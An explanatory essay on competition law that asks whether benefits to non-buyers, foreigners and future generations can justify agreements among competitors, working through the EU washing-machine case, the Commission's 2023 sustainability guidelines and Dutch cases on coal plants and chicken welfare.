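# Counting benefits to non-consumers and future people when judging agreements among competitors

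## What is the question, and how do the legal tests work?

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) restricts what rival firms may agree among themselves about prices, output, quality and other things on which they would normally compete. The usual worry is that such agreements harm customers. But some also have benefits, some of which can reach people who buy nothing from the firms or who are not yet born. Lawyers and economists disagree about whether an authority or a court should weigh those benefits against the harm to customers. The dispute developed around environmental agreements, and it now also matters for proposals that AI developers jointly slow down.

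For example, in September 1997 most of Europe's washing-machine manufacturers, acting through their trade association CECED, agreed to stop making and importing their least efficient models. EU labels graded machines from A (best) to G (worst) by the electricity they used per kilogram of laundry. The manufacturers dropped E, F and G after the end of 1997 and D two years later, with exceptions for a few types such as very small machines. The less efficient machines were generally cheaper. The European Commission, in its *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), estimated that bringing such a machine up to grade C would cost €6 to €60, or up to 11.5% of the average selling price. By the manufacturers' figures, a general move to roughly the agreed efficiency level would raise prices by 1–2% in northern Europe and by 8–14% in southern Europe and the UK, where people bought more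 of the low grades.

Lower electricity bills would repay buyers for the higher price within 9 to 40 months, and the average machine lasted 12 years. Other people would benefit too, because power stations would burn less fuel. The manufacturers expected the agreement to cut pollution by 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 17,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide by 2010, plus a smaller amount of nitrous oxide. The Commission, the EU's executive and competition enforcer, valued the carbon dioxide cuts at €41–61 a tonne and the sulphur dioxide cuts at €4,000–7,000 a tonne. Including nitrous oxide, the total was between €230 million and €360 million. The Commission concluded that society's gain was more than seven times the extra purchase cost, and it let the agreement run until the end of 2001.

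The Commission also went further than it needed to, writing that gains on that scale would have been enough for users even if the individual buyers of washing machines had gained nothing. If the savings on electricity had been zero, buyers would have paid more for their machines, and most of the benefit would have gone to other people. Should the agreement still have been lawful?

### Who pays and who gains

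The manufacturers' promise was a restraint, an agreement among competitors to limit what they would otherwise do. To judge how much harm a restraint does, an authority first defines the relevant market, the set of products and places that buyers treat as substitutes. Here it was household washing machines in the European Economic Area (the EU and some neighbouring countries). Hand washing, launderettes and shared machines were not serious alternatives for most households, and manufacturers supplied the whole area from a few factories. Grade A and grade G machines were in the same market because people bought both to do the same job.

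Economists measure the harm to buyers as a loss of consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would pay and what she does pay. Someone who would pay up to €500 for a basic washing machine and gets one for €400 has a surplus of €100. If the restraint adds €55 to the cheapest price, the middle of the €40–70 range in a washing-machine example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), her surplus falls to €45. A neighbour whose limit was €430 goes without a machine and loses the €30 of surplus he would have had. But if the better machine takes €30 a year off her bills for five years, she ends up €95 ahead, before any discount for having to wait for the savings.

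The cleaner air, by contrast, is an externality, an effect on people other than the buyer and the seller, which neither has much reason to take into account. Externalities also explain why the manufacturers wanted an agreement. A manufacturer that dropped its cheap models alone would have lost those sales to its rivals. Information campaigns could have only a limited effect because, as the European Commission noted in 2000, shoppers do not consider the harm that pollution does to others when they choose a machine. The usual remedy for externalities is regulation or a tax. In its 2023 guidelines, the Commission treats agreements between firms as a secondary remedy for problems that public policy has left unsolved.

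Total welfare is the sum of everybody's gains and losses:

change in total welfare = change in consumer surplus + change in producers' profits + change in externalities

Economists often leave out the last term and count only the buyers and sellers in one market, which changes the result here. If the €55 price rise just covers the manufacturer's extra costs, profits stay the same. The buyer saves only €40 on her bills, and the cleaner air is worth €60 to other people. Buyers therefore lose €15 on each machine, while total welfare rises by €45. An authority that considers only consumer surplus would object to the agreement, but one that uses total welfare, including externalities, would approve it.

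That does not settle which other people's benefits count, and the answer differs between bodies of law. The possible beneficiaries fall into five groups.

1. **Buyers in the market.** These are the in-market consumers: the shops that buy washing machines from manufacturers and the households that buy them from shops. All their gains belong here, including the cleaner air that they breathe themselves.
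2. **Buyers in other markets.** They buy some other product, which the restraint makes cheaper or better. If more efficient machines put less dirty water into rivers and a water company can then treat its supply at lower cost, its customers may gain in this way.
3. **Other residents.** They live in the country or bloc whose law applies, and they gain without buying anything. Even a very common product leaves many people in this group. In the 1990s the share of households with a washing machine ran from 96% in Spain down to 77% in Sweden.
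4. **People abroad.** Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet, wherever the power station stands. Sometimes nearly all the benefit is foreign: when clothing brands agree to buy only sustainable cotton, it is the places where the cotton grows that save water and fertiliser.
5. **Future people.** They are not yet born when someone has to judge the restraint. A buyer whose electricity bills stay low for the next twelve years is not one of them. She is a buyer in the market who has to wait for part of her benefit.

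Out-of-market benefits are gains to anyone other than the buyers of the products an agreement covers. One person can benefit both as a buyer and in another capacity, such as a driver who pays extra for cleaner fuel and also lives next to a busy road. In Europe, it matters a great deal how far the law allows her gains as a resident to be counted.

### Four legal tests

EU law works in two steps, both in Article 101 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020). Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between firms that may affect trade between member states and that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Some agreements, especially price fixing, are so harmful by nature that an authority need not show their effect on the market. Lawyers call these restrictions by object. For other agreements, the authority must show an actual or likely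 effect on competition. An agreement that fails both steps is automatically void, so no party can enforce it in court.

Article 101(3) is the way out. It lifts the prohibition from an agreement that meets four conditions:

- it improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- it allows consumers "a fair share of the resulting benefit";
- it imposes no restriction that the firms could do without in reaching those aims;
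- it does not give the firms the chance to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

An agreement has to meet all four conditions, and a gain under one, however large, does not make up for failing another. The European Commission applies them in a 2023 example in which manufacturers jointly withdraw the three worst grades of washing machine, about 35% of sales. The average machine becomes more efficient. Advertising had already failed to shift demand because many shoppers struggled to weigh future bills against today's price, so a less restrictive method would not have worked. Most buyers recover the extra cost within four years, and the machines last at least five. The manufacturers still compete on price and innovation. Out-of-market benefits can count, if at all, only under the second condition, which depends on who "consumers" are and what share is fair.

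An agreement that restricts competition by object can still be exempted. The European Commission found that the real washing-machine agreement was such a restriction, because nearly all the manufacturers had given up an important feature on which they used to compete, but it granted the exemption.

Dutch law has the same structure. Article 6 of the Competition Act (*Mededingingswet*) prohibits agreements that restrict competition on the Dutch market, makes them void, and exempts those that meet the same four conditions. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2009), however, a national authority or court that applies national law to an agreement which may affect trade between member states must also apply Article 101. National law may not then prohibit an agreement that Article 101 allows, and a more generous reading of national law cannot make lawful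 an agreement that Article 101 prohibits. For products sold across borders, Dutch law can therefore be generous only within the limits of EU law.

The UK also copied the model, and has applied its version without Article 101 since the end of 2020. The Chapter I prohibition, in section 2 of the Competition Act 1998, covers agreements that restrict competition within the UK. Section 9 exempts agreements that meet the four conditions, which are in almost the same words and include the fair share for consumers. Because the wording is so close, any difference between the EU, the Netherlands and the UK over whose benefits count comes from interpretation and policy.

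In US law, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade, with no exemption clause. Read literally, it would ban many ordinary contracts, so the Supreme Court interprets it as banning only unreasonable restraints. Judges use two main methods to decide what is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain agreements, such as naked price fixing or naked limits on output, without hearing a justification. Under the rule of reason, they compare harm and benefit in stages. The plaintiff must first show that the restraint substantially harms competition in a relevant market. If the plaintiff does, the defendants must show a procompetitive justification, such as a better product. The plaintiff can then argue that the defendants could have achieved the same thing with less harm to competition. If that fails, the court may weigh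 the harm against the benefit.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on which method the judge picks. If the washing-machine manufacturers had made their agreement in the US, the plaintiffs would have called it a naked limit on output, while the manufacturers would have called it a product standard. If the plaintiffs had won that argument, the court would not have considered lower electricity bills or cleaner air. European law has no equivalent of the per se rule, so firms can always argue for an exemption, although they seldom have a strong case for the worst agreements.

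### Who decides, and what each decision is worth

The washing-machine manufacturers asked the Commission for permission in October 1997 and got their answer more than two years later, by which time they had already carried out much of the plan. The Council of the European Union abolished this system of prior approval with Regulation 1/2003, which took effect in 2004. Whether an agreement is lawful now depends on whether it meets the four conditions, without any prior decision, so firms have to judge this for themselves. An authority or claimant must prove that an agreement restricts competition, but the firms must prove that it meets the four conditions, with real evidence of the benefits. If they get it wrong, the agreement is void and the Commission can fine each of them up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. Dutch and UK firms are in the same position under their own laws, and American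 firms have never had a general system of prior approval.

A cautious board may well drop an agreement that a court would have upheld. To help, the Commission offers informal guidance letters on novel questions. It can also formally declare that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, but only on its own initiative and where the EU's public interest requires it, so no firm can demand such a ruling. National authorities cannot make these declarations, and the most they can decide in a firm's favour is that they see no grounds for action. Some of this may change because the EU is revising the regulation. MLex, in *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), reported a timetable under which member states would not agree the new text before 2027.

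Because nobody can give them permission, firms have to read the available legal texts, which carry very different weight. Treaties and statutes, here Article 101, the two Competition Acts and the Sherman Act, rank highest. Court rulings come next, because courts have the final say on what those texts mean. For Article 101, the final say belongs to the Court of Justice of the European Union. An authority's decision in a single case ranks lower because courts can overturn it, but it has legal force while it stands. For example, a national court may not contradict a Commission decision about the same agreement. The washing-machine exemption was a decision of this kind and covered one agreement for about four years. Firms with a different agreement can cite it in their defence, but it doesn't protect them.

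Guidelines have even less legal force. They explain how an authority reads the law and intends to apply it. Firms can reasonably expect the authority to follow its own guidelines, but courts need not, and the European Commission states in its 2023 guidelines that the Court of Justice remains free to interpret Article 101 differently. A minister's encouragement carries less weight still. Firms that restrict competition because a government urged them to are liable unless the law required them to do it.

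A promise not to enforce carries the least legal weight, though it can matter most in practice. An authority may announce that it will not investigate or fine a certain type of agreement, or it may close a file. According to European Sources Online, a database of material about the EU, the Commission closed its files on two similar agreements, covering dishwashers and electric water heaters. Neither step makes an agreement lawful. A promise by the Dutch authority does not bind the Commission, which can take over a case and end the national authority's power to act on it. Customers can still sue in a national court. In the US, the Justice Department sometimes tells firms in a letter that it has no present intention of challenging their plan, but private plaintiffs can still sue and, if they win, collect three times their loss.

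## Whose benefits count in EU law?

Article 101(3) requires that consumers receive a fair share of an agreement's benefits, but the Treaty does not define "consumer" or specify how large a fair share must be. The Commission interpreted both terms generously in the washing-machine case and much more strictly since. The EU courts have ruled on parts of the problem, but never directly on an agreement that makes its buyers somewhat worse off while benefiting other people by a larger amount.

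### How the Commission narrowed the rule

In its washing-machine decision, dated 1999 but adopted on 24 January 2000, the Commission treated cleaner air for society as a fair share for consumers, even if the buyers had gained nothing. Manuel Martínez López, an official who summarised the case in the Commission's Competition Policy Newsletter (2000), wrote that consumers gained both individually and "for society as a whole". On that reading, people who have never owned a washing machine still count as consumers under Article 101(3).

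But the buyers did save money, so the Commission never had to rely on the point, which it has since played down. In the European Union's *Out-of-Market Efficiencies in Competition Enforcement* (2023), a note to the OECD, the Commission called the passage "a sort of obiter dictum", meaning a remark on which the result did not depend. It added that the decision had left unclear how much weight the environmental gains carried. Today it would count such gains only if they had a clear link or overlap with the buyers of the product.

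The change came in 2004, when the Commission published guidelines to help firms apply the four conditions themselves, because they were about to lose the option of asking for permission. The guidelines defined consumers as the direct and indirect customers for the products that an agreement covers, including firms that use those products as inputs. They also required full compensation, meaning that the benefits must leave these buyers as a group no worse off. Some buyers may lose if others gain enough, but gains to people who buy none of the products cannot make up for buyers' losses, however large those gains are.

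Under paragraph 43 of the 2004 guidelines, the Commission weighs harm and benefit within each relevant market. Gains to customers in one market cannot normally make up for losses to customers in another, unrelated one. An exception applies if the two markets are related and the group that loses is "substantially the same" as the group that gains. For example, an exporter who sends containers from Germany to Japan buys both the lorry journey to the port and the sea crossing, which are separate markets. If an agreement makes the lorry journey more expensive but improves the crossing, the same exporter bears the loss and receives the benefit.

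The example comes from a 2002 judgment about shipping lines that had jointly fixed prices for the overland part of the journey. The court held that an agreement's benefits need not arise on the market where it restricts competition, and that gains on any other market could count in appropriate cases. The Commission used narrower language in its 2004 guidelines, responding in a footnote that the customers on both markets had been the same.

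### What the courts have decided

The question of whose benefits count arose again in a dispute about medicines. The Spanish authorities kept the prices of medicines low, and Spanish wholesalers resold some of them in countries such as the UK, where prices were higher. Glaxo, a British drug company, then charged the wholesalers more for medicines they meant to export. It argued that the resale trade reduced the revenue it could spend on research into new medicines. The Commission refused an exemption in 2001. The Court of First Instance (2006), now the General Court, annulled part of that decision because the Commission had not properly examined the argument about research, and the European Court of Justice left that result in place in 2009.

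The 2006 GlaxoSmithKline judgment gives only limited support for counting benefits to outsiders. The judges accepted that the advantages of an agreement may arise on markets other than the relevant one, but that point concerns the first of the four conditions, whether there is any gain at all. They did not decide whether enough of the gain would reach the customers who paid for it. The likely beneficiaries were also future customers of the industry, patients who would one day take the new medicines.

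Later in 2006 the Court of Justice considered how to treat an agreement that harms some consumers in the market. In Asnef-Equifax, a case about Spanish lenders that shared a register of their borrowers' credit records, some applicants would have to pay more interest or would get no loan. The Court held that this did not rule out an exemption if the overall effect on consumers in the relevant markets was favourable. Gains to some consumers can therefore offset losses to others in those markets. The Court did not consider people outside the market.

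The MasterCard case comes closest to the question. Under MasterCard's rules, a shop's bank paid a fee to the cardholder's bank on every card payment and passed it on to the shop. MasterCard argued that the fee balanced the system, because cardholders were less willing to pay for using a card than shops were for accepting one. The Commission prohibited the fee on cross-border payments in 2007. MasterCard had offered economic models rather than evidence. Some countries' card schemes had worked without such a fee for decades, and people there used their cards more than almost anywhere else in Europe.

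The Court of Justice upheld the prohibition in 2014. It accepted that an authority should consider gains on a separate but connected market, here the gains to cardholders. But those gains could not by themselves make up for the harm to shops without proof of an appreciable advantage for the shops, particularly since shops and cardholders were not substantially the same customers.

This rules out an agreement whose benefits all go to other people. It is less clear how the Court would treat an agreement that gives buyers a real gain that is smaller than their loss. Take the machine from the earlier example, which costs €55 more, saves its buyer €40 and gives other people €60 worth of cleaner air. The buyer has an appreciable advantage on the relevant market, so the wording of MasterCard does not clearly exclude counting the €60. The wording of Asnef-Equifax suggests that the €60 should not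 count, because a loss of €15 per buyer is hard to describe as favourable. The agreement fails under the Commission's guidelines.

The Commission has admitted that this is unsettled. According to the European Union note, the EU courts have not explicitly addressed out-of-market benefits or their relation to full compensation, but have consistently upheld the Commission's analysis of benefits. The claim that they have consistently done so is slightly overstated, given the outcome in GlaxoSmithKline.

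The Commission stretched paragraph 43 to a limited extent in its 2013 decision on Air Canada, United and Lufthansa, members of the Star Alliance that shared revenue on flights between Europe and North America. It worried that premium passengers between Frankfurt and New York might pay more. The airlines replied that passengers on connecting routes, such as Prague–Frankfurt–New York, would benefit. The Commission agreed to count gains on such routes if the two groups of passengers overlapped considerably, but only the gains to people who also travelled on the Frankfurt–New York route. The gains did not outweigh the harm, and the airlines had to offer take-off and landing slots to competitors.

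In its OECD note, the Commission gave several reasons for insisting on full compensation for buyers. Without it, all the benefits might go to the firms or to people whom the agreement never harmed, and there would be no obvious minimum for the buyers' share. Authorities would have to examine effects in remote markets. They would also have to weigh price rises against benefits such as a stable climate or freedom of expression, for which they have neither the expertise nor a democratic mandate. Authorities in different member states would probably make these assessments differently.

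Some lawyers reply that the environment is a special case because Article 11 of the Treaty requires the EU to integrate environmental protection into all its policies. The Commission answered that neighbouring articles give similar standing to employment, social protection, the fight against discrimination, consumer protection and animal welfare, so it has no legal basis for favouring the climate. This is a fair argument against favouring environmental benefits, but it does not show that "consumers" means only buyers, an assumption the Commission itself did not make in 2000, or that a "share" of a benefit must be large enough to cancel a loss. The Dutch authority interpreted the same words differently, as the next section explains.

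### Three kinds of benefit

The European Commission returned to the subject in chapter 9 of its 2023 guidelines, which covers sustainability agreements among competitors on issues such as climate change, human rights, living incomes and animal welfare. Colangelo's *The EU Commission's Guidelines on Horizontal Cooperation Agreements* describes the chapter as cautiously confirming the Commission's traditional position while including broader forms of benefit. The Commission still requires that buyers be fully compensated, but it now accepts more kinds of benefit as compensation.

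Firms must prove the benefits of their agreement before those benefits count. If they claim that it reduces water pollution, they must explain how and estimate by how much. They must also show that the restraint is indispensable. It usually isn't where shoppers already want the greener product, because a firm can sell it to them without an agreement. It may be indispensable where the first firm to sell a new product would have to pay to advertise it and rivals would then copy it for free, or where buyers misjudge what they will save later. Firms cannot defend an agreement as necessary for obeying a law that already binds each of them, although they may agree to go substantially further than the law.

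The Commission then distinguishes three kinds of benefit to buyers.

Individual use value is what a buyer gets from using the product. Vegetables grown with organic fertiliser may taste better or be healthier, and a product made of something more durable than plastic may last longer. A lower price also counts as individual use value. If detergent makers agree to sell concentrated liquid in small bottles, they save on materials, transport and storage, and a lower price may make up for the reduced choice.

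Individual non-use value is what a buyer gets from knowing that her purchase does less harm to others. Someone may pay more for a washing liquid that cleans no better but pollutes less water, or for furniture made with wood from a sustainably managed forest. The Commission treats this as a form of quality, and firms can measure it by what buyers are willing to pay. Firms need evidence of buyers' actual preferences and may not substitute their own. Surveys must give people enough context, because their answers to hypothetical questions often differ from what they do in a shop.

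Collective benefits are gains that reach a wider section of society, whether or not individual buyers value them. The Commission included them because altruism has limits, so if most people won't pay extra for a product made with a clean but expensive technology, companies may need an agreement to phase out the dirty one. Such an agreement often has to cover most of the market. If only two of ten manufacturers stop selling polluting washing machines, buyers can still get them from the other eight.

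Firms that want to rely on collective benefits must do four things:

1. describe the benefits clearly and provide evidence that they have occurred or are likely to occur;
2. define clearly who the beneficiaries are;
3. demonstrate that the buyers in the relevant market substantially overlap with the beneficiaries or form part of them;
4. demonstrate that the buyers' own share of the collective benefits, together with any use and non-use value, outweighs the harm to them.

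The last requirement comes down to a sum:

use value + non-use value + buyers' share of collective benefits ≥ harm to buyers

Only benefits to buyers count, so a collective benefit counts at full value only if everyone who receives it is also a buyer. The Commission has extended the logic of paragraph 43 from related markets to society at large, and now looks for customers who are also residents rather than customers who buy two services.

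In a footnote, the Commission warns that a substantial overlap is less likely when the benefits spread over a large section of society. This is odd, because the buyers of almost any product "form part of" humanity, and humanity benefits when a factory emits less carbon dioxide. Read literally, the overlap requirement should then be met. In practice, the size of the buyers' share may matter more than the overlap. Only about one person in eighteen lives in the EU. If climate damage fell equally on everyone alive, and an agreement on a product that every EU resident buys avoided €100 million of damage, only about €5.5 million of that benefit would go to the product's buyers. Real damage is not spread evenly, but the order of magnitude explains why climate agreements do badly under this test.

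### Fuel, cotton and washing machines

The Commission's example of an overlap is cleaner fuel. Drivers who buy it also breathe the air as citizens, so their gain from less pollution can count if it makes up for what the agreement costs them. The Commission gives no figures, but suppose that more expensive fuel costs a region's drivers €50 million a year and the cleaner air is worth €80 million a year to all residents, including drivers. If drivers are 70% of residents and breathe the same air as everyone else, their share is €56 million and the agreement passes this test. If they are half, their share is €40 million and the agreement fails, even though the region as a whole still gains €30 million.

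Sustainable cotton is treated differently, because the people who gain from it live where it grows and hardly any of them buy the clothes in question. The Commission therefore expects no substantial overlap between those who benefit and those who buy. A benefit such as cleaner water in a farming village can count only as far as European shoppers are willing to pay more for the clothes because of it.

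The 2023 washing-machine example, in which all the manufacturers stop selling the three worst grades, is the only one the Commission works through to an exemption in detail. People who used to buy those grades pay on average at least €40 to €70 more. The average buyer recovers that in one to two years through lower electricity and water bills, which implies savings of between €20 and €70 a year, and nearly everyone recovers it within the life of the machine. Buyers also share in the benefits of cleaner air and water, and their share is large because almost everybody uses a washing machine.

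The agreement would pass without the environmental benefits, because the lower bills alone more than cover the price rise. So the example doesn't show what happens when buyers are fully compensated only if collective benefits count. Bellis (2023), a competition lawyer, complained that the chapter treats agreements that may raise prices with suspicion, and the choice of example partly supports his complaint.

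The Commission also counts environmental benefits only so far as other rules do not already deal with the pollution. Since 2005, power stations in the EU have had to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, under a cap on the total. If washing machines use less electricity, power stations need fewer allowances, and another company can buy the spare ones and emit the carbon dioxide instead. The Commission calls this the waterbed effect. Unless the cap is lowered too, total emissions may not fall at all. Much of the climate benefit the Commission credited to the manufacturers in 2000 might therefore not count if they made the same agreement now. The cuts in sulphur dioxide, which this cap does not cover, would be easier to defend.

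### Benefits that come later

Many restraints hurt buyers at once and help them only after some years. Such restraints can still be exempted, but the longer the delay, the larger the benefit must be, because it also has to make up for the losses in the meantime. Firms must also discount later benefits to what they are worth today. In its 2004 guidelines, the Commission explained that saving €100 now is worth more than saving €100 next year, and that the discount rate should reflect inflation and lost interest.

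Discounting makes little difference for a washing machine. The buyer in the earlier example paid €55 more and saved €30 a year for five years, which left her €95 ahead before discounting. At 3% a year, with each saving at the end of the year, the €150 is worth about €137 today and her gain falls to about €82. If the same €150 came as a single sum after thirty years, it would be worth about €62, barely more than the extra €55 she paid. After forty years it would be worth about €46, and the agreement would fail.

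The Commission also states, in a footnote, that future benefits may count "to the extent that they will accrue to consumers in the relevant market". Discounting makes a distant benefit smaller, but this rule can exclude it altogether. Suppose cement makers agree on a cleaner and more expensive process, and most of the avoided damage would have occurred after 2100. Hardly any of today's buyers will be alive then, so their share of that benefit is close to nothing even at a discount rate of zero.

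The Commission uses the familiar definition of sustainable development, under which today's consumption must not compromise the ability of future generations to meet their own needs. But that definition determines which agreements chapter 9 covers, not whose benefits can justify them. When the Commission weighs an agreement's benefits against its harms, future generations matter mainly through non-use value. The Commission expressly recognises that buyers may accept a higher price in order to benefit future generations, and it counts the amount they would pay. A benefit to people in 2100 therefore has no value under Article 101(3) if today's buyers would pay nothing for it.

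Future people who will buy the product are harder to classify. Someone born in 2040 may buy cement in 2070 while the agreement is still running. The Commission assesses the overall impact on consumers of the product and does not limit that group to people who are alive when the agreement starts. Firms could therefore argue that this buyer's higher price and cleaner air both belong in the calculation. The Commission has not addressed this argument, which in any case would not extend to people who never buy cement.

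### The soft safe harbour

Firms need not count benefits if their agreement does not restrict competition. The Commission lists kinds of agreement that generally fall outside Article 101, such as a promise to stop using single-use plastics in the firms' own offices, a joint campaign to raise awareness, or a shared database of suppliers that leaves each firm free to buy where it likes. If a government has failed to enforce a ban in a binding international treaty, for example on child labour, competitors may also agree to obey it, provided the ban is sufficiently precise.

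For agreements on common sustainability standards, the Commission offers what it calls a soft safe harbour. Such a standard is unlikely to have appreciable negative effects on competition if it meets all of these conditions:

1. the process for developing it is transparent, and every interested competitor can take part;
2. firms that do not want to join have no obligation, direct or indirect, to comply;
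3. firms that do join may have to follow binding rules but remain free to apply higher standards;
4. the firms exchange no commercially sensitive information beyond what the standard needs;
5. outsiders have effective and non-discriminatory access to the standard and can adopt it later;
6. either the standard does not lead to a significant rise in price or a significant fall in quality, or the firms' combined share is at most 20% of every relevant market that the standard affects.

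The last condition allows very different agreements. In one of the Commission's examples, all breakfast cereal producers agree to stop using oversized boxes. The agreement covers the whole market but passes because packaging costs fall and the wholesale price drops by about 0.5%. In another, fruit traders create a fair-trade label for which shoppers pay more. That agreement passes because the traders' market shares range from 12% for pineapples to 20% for mangoes and they still sell other fruit.

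A standard that raises prices significantly across most of an industry meets neither alternative. Yet collective benefits usually require this kind of agreement, since a small group of firms cannot clean the air while its rivals sell the dirty product. There is no presumption against an agreement outside the safe harbour, but it needs an individual assessment and, if it harms competition, an exemption. Authorities can still intervene against agreements inside the safe harbour if, for instance, several standards together push up prices.

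Any plan to hold back a product or a technology faces two limits. An agreement that limits the firms' output of the product concerned does not qualify as a sustainability standard, so it cannot use the safe harbour. A standard that disguises price fixing, or limits on output, quality or innovation, is a restriction by object. The Commission's example is its 2021 decision against German carmakers that had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

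A sustainability objective can still help the firms at this first stage. If they substantiate that this is the main object of their agreement, and this raises reasonable doubt about whether the agreement is harmful by nature, the Commission will examine its effects rather than treat it as a restriction by object.

### What the Commission has done with the chapter

According to the law firm De Brauw (2025), firms seem to have sent the Commission no sustainability plans to review for almost three years after it made informal guidance easier to obtain in 2022. The Commission issued its first guidance letter on such a plan on 9 July 2025, in response to a request from APM Terminals, a port operator. The plan was for port operators to replace diesel container-handling equipment in European ports with electric machines. The operators wanted to buy the machines jointly and agree on technical specifications,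 partly so that chargers from different suppliers would work together.

The Commission found no concerns under Article 101, subject to safeguards described in Slaughter and May's *EC issues guidance on sustainability agreement to reduce CO2 emissions*. Each operator must remain free to buy on its own, the volume they pool must be capped, and they may share sensitive information only where strictly necessary for the agreement. The Commission's guidance letter is valid for five years. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *European Commission issues informal guidance on a sustainability agreement*, this was the first time the Commission applied Article 101 to a sustainability agreement after adopting the 2023 guidelines.

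The Commission published another letter on the same day, about carmakers that wanted to negotiate patent licences as a group. Arnold & Porter's *First Informal Guidance Letters on Sustainability-Related Agreements* (2025) reports that it raised no concerns there either. In 2025 the Commission also approved an agreement on indicative prices for French wine made to organic or similar environmental standards. The prices cover the cost of production plus a profit of up to 20%. Paul Hastings' *Is Coordination Between Competitors Sustainable Under EU Antitrust Law* explains that the opinion rests on a separate exclusion for agriculture, which the European Parliament and the Council wrote into farm law. The Commission therefore did not have to ask whether wine drinkers received full compensation for any higher price they paid for a greener product.

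None of these cases tested collective benefits. In the ports case, the safeguards left no harm to buyers, so the cleaner air did not have to outweigh any. The Commission wrote in 2023 that it had little experience of measuring collective benefits and would publish more guidance on them once it had dealt with enough concrete cases.

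## Why did the Dutch authority count society as a whole, and what remains of that?

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), which enforces Dutch competition law, at first shared the Commission's view that an agreement must fully compensate its buyers. On that basis it objected to two plans that became test cases, one to close coal-fired power stations and one to improve the lives of chickens. In 2020 it proposed to count benefits to society as a whole when judging some environmental agreements. In 2023 it gave up that reading of the law, but promised not to pursue many of the agreements that the reading would have allowed.

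### Five coal plants

In September 2013, Dutch employers, trade unions, environmental organisations and public authorities signed the Energy Agreement, a plan to make the country's energy supply more sustainable. Under the agreement, electricity producers would close five coal-fired power stations built in the 1980s, three at the start of 2016 and two in mid-2017. These plants made up about 10% of Dutch generating capacity. The producers' trade association, Energie-Nederland, asked ACM whether competition law allowed the closures.

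ACM concluded in its *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt* that it probably did not. Once the coal plants closed, more expensive plants would have to run more often to meet the same demand. The energy research institute ECN calculated that wholesale electricity prices would be about 0.9% higher on average from 2016 to 2021, costing Dutch users €75 million a year.

The benefit was cleaner air, which ACM counted only until the end of 2021 because ECN expected all five plants to have closed for commercial reasons by then anyway. To value this benefit, ACM used shadow prices, which are money values for things that nobody buys or sells. National caps applied to nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide, so ACM valued cuts in these at what the country would save on other measures to stay under the caps (the prevention cost). Fine dust had no cap, so ACM used an estimate of the harm to people's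 health and life expectancy (the damage cost).

| Pollutant | Average cut per year | Shadow price | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1.5 million kg | €9.40 per kg | €14.1 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2.0 million kg | €5.40 per kg | €10.8 million |
| Fine dust | 0.1 million kg | €44.30 per kg | €4.4 million |
| Carbon dioxide | 4.7 million tonnes | none | €0 |

That comes to roughly €30 million a year, well under half the cost to users.

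ACM counted zero benefit for carbon dioxide because of the waterbed effect, since other companies could use the allowances that the closed plants no longer needed. It accepted that those companies would save money, but the savings would be spread over the whole trading area, and Dutch electricity users would see very little of them.

Energie-Nederland replied that the producers would invest in offshore wind only if the closures went ahead. Its consultants, Ecorys, added that higher electricity prices would save the government €18 million a year in subsidies for renewable energy. ACM did not think that these benefits followed directly from the closures, and added that €18 million would not have filled the €45 million gap. Energie-Nederland also argued that a lower price for allowances might lead the EU to issue fewer of them later. ACM found this too uncertain to count, because firms have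 to prove that they qualify for an exemption.

Many people thought that ACM had left out most of the benefits. Henk Don, a member of its board, answered them in an October 2013 newspaper article, *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*. He wrote that benefits to anyone other than the buyers could not count, because producers could otherwise choose a public interest for themselves and make their customers pay for it. He thought that weighing buyers' losses against other people's gains was a political decision that belonged to the government and needed democratic approval.

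Counting the rest of Dutch society would not have saved the plan, however. Nearly everyone in the Netherlands uses electricity, and ACM's €30 million was already the value of cleaner air to the whole country. The plan failed because ACM counted no benefit from lower carbon dioxide emissions. If the cut had been real, a price of about €10 a tonne would have closed the gap, and the Commission had used €41–61 a tonne for washing machines in 2000. But most of the benefit from a cooler climate goes to people outside the Netherlands, so the result would still have depended on whether benefits to foreigners count.

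### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In February 2013, Dutch poultry farmers, meat processors and supermarkets agreed on a plan called the Chicken of Tomorrow. From 2020, supermarkets would sell only chicken that met a new minimum standard. The birds would live for 45 days instead of 40, with 19 to a square metre instead of 21, some straw or grain to peck at, and at least six hours of unbroken darkness a day instead of four. Farms would also emit less ammonia and fine dust. Supermarkets sold about 95% of the chicken that Dutch households bought, so shoppers who wanted ordinary chicken would have had few other places to buy it.

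The main beneficiaries were the chickens, which are not consumers, so their welfare could count only as far as shoppers valued it. Mulder, Zomer and colleagues (2014) measured this value in *Economische effecten van 'Kip van Morgen'*, using a choice experiment with 1,603 households. Each respondent answered fifteen questions, choosing each time to buy one of two packs of chicken or neither. The packs differed in price and six other features, such as the bird's lifespan and whether it could go outside.

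The researchers then estimated how strongly each feature, including the price, affected people's choices. Dividing the weight of a feature by the weight of the price gives the amount that people would pay for it:

willingness to pay for a feature = weight of the feature ÷ weight of one euro on the price

One bird fewer per square metre had a weight of 0.032 and one euro on the price had a weight of 0.284, so an average shopper would pay about 11 cents more per 500 grams for the extra room. An extra day of life was worth about 2.3 cents per 500 grams. The Chicken of Tomorrow offered five more days and two fewer birds per square metre, which together were worth 34 cents per 500 grams, or 68 cents per kilo of breast fillet.

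The study used shadow prices, as in the coal case, to value the reductions in ammonia and dust at 14 cents a kilo. It didn't reduce this figure to allow for people who eat no chicken. The plan's target for antibiotics added no benefit because farmers were going to meet it anyway. The total benefit was 82 cents a kilo, against an extra cost of €1.46, and ACM announced in January 2015 its conclusion that shoppers would lose on balance.

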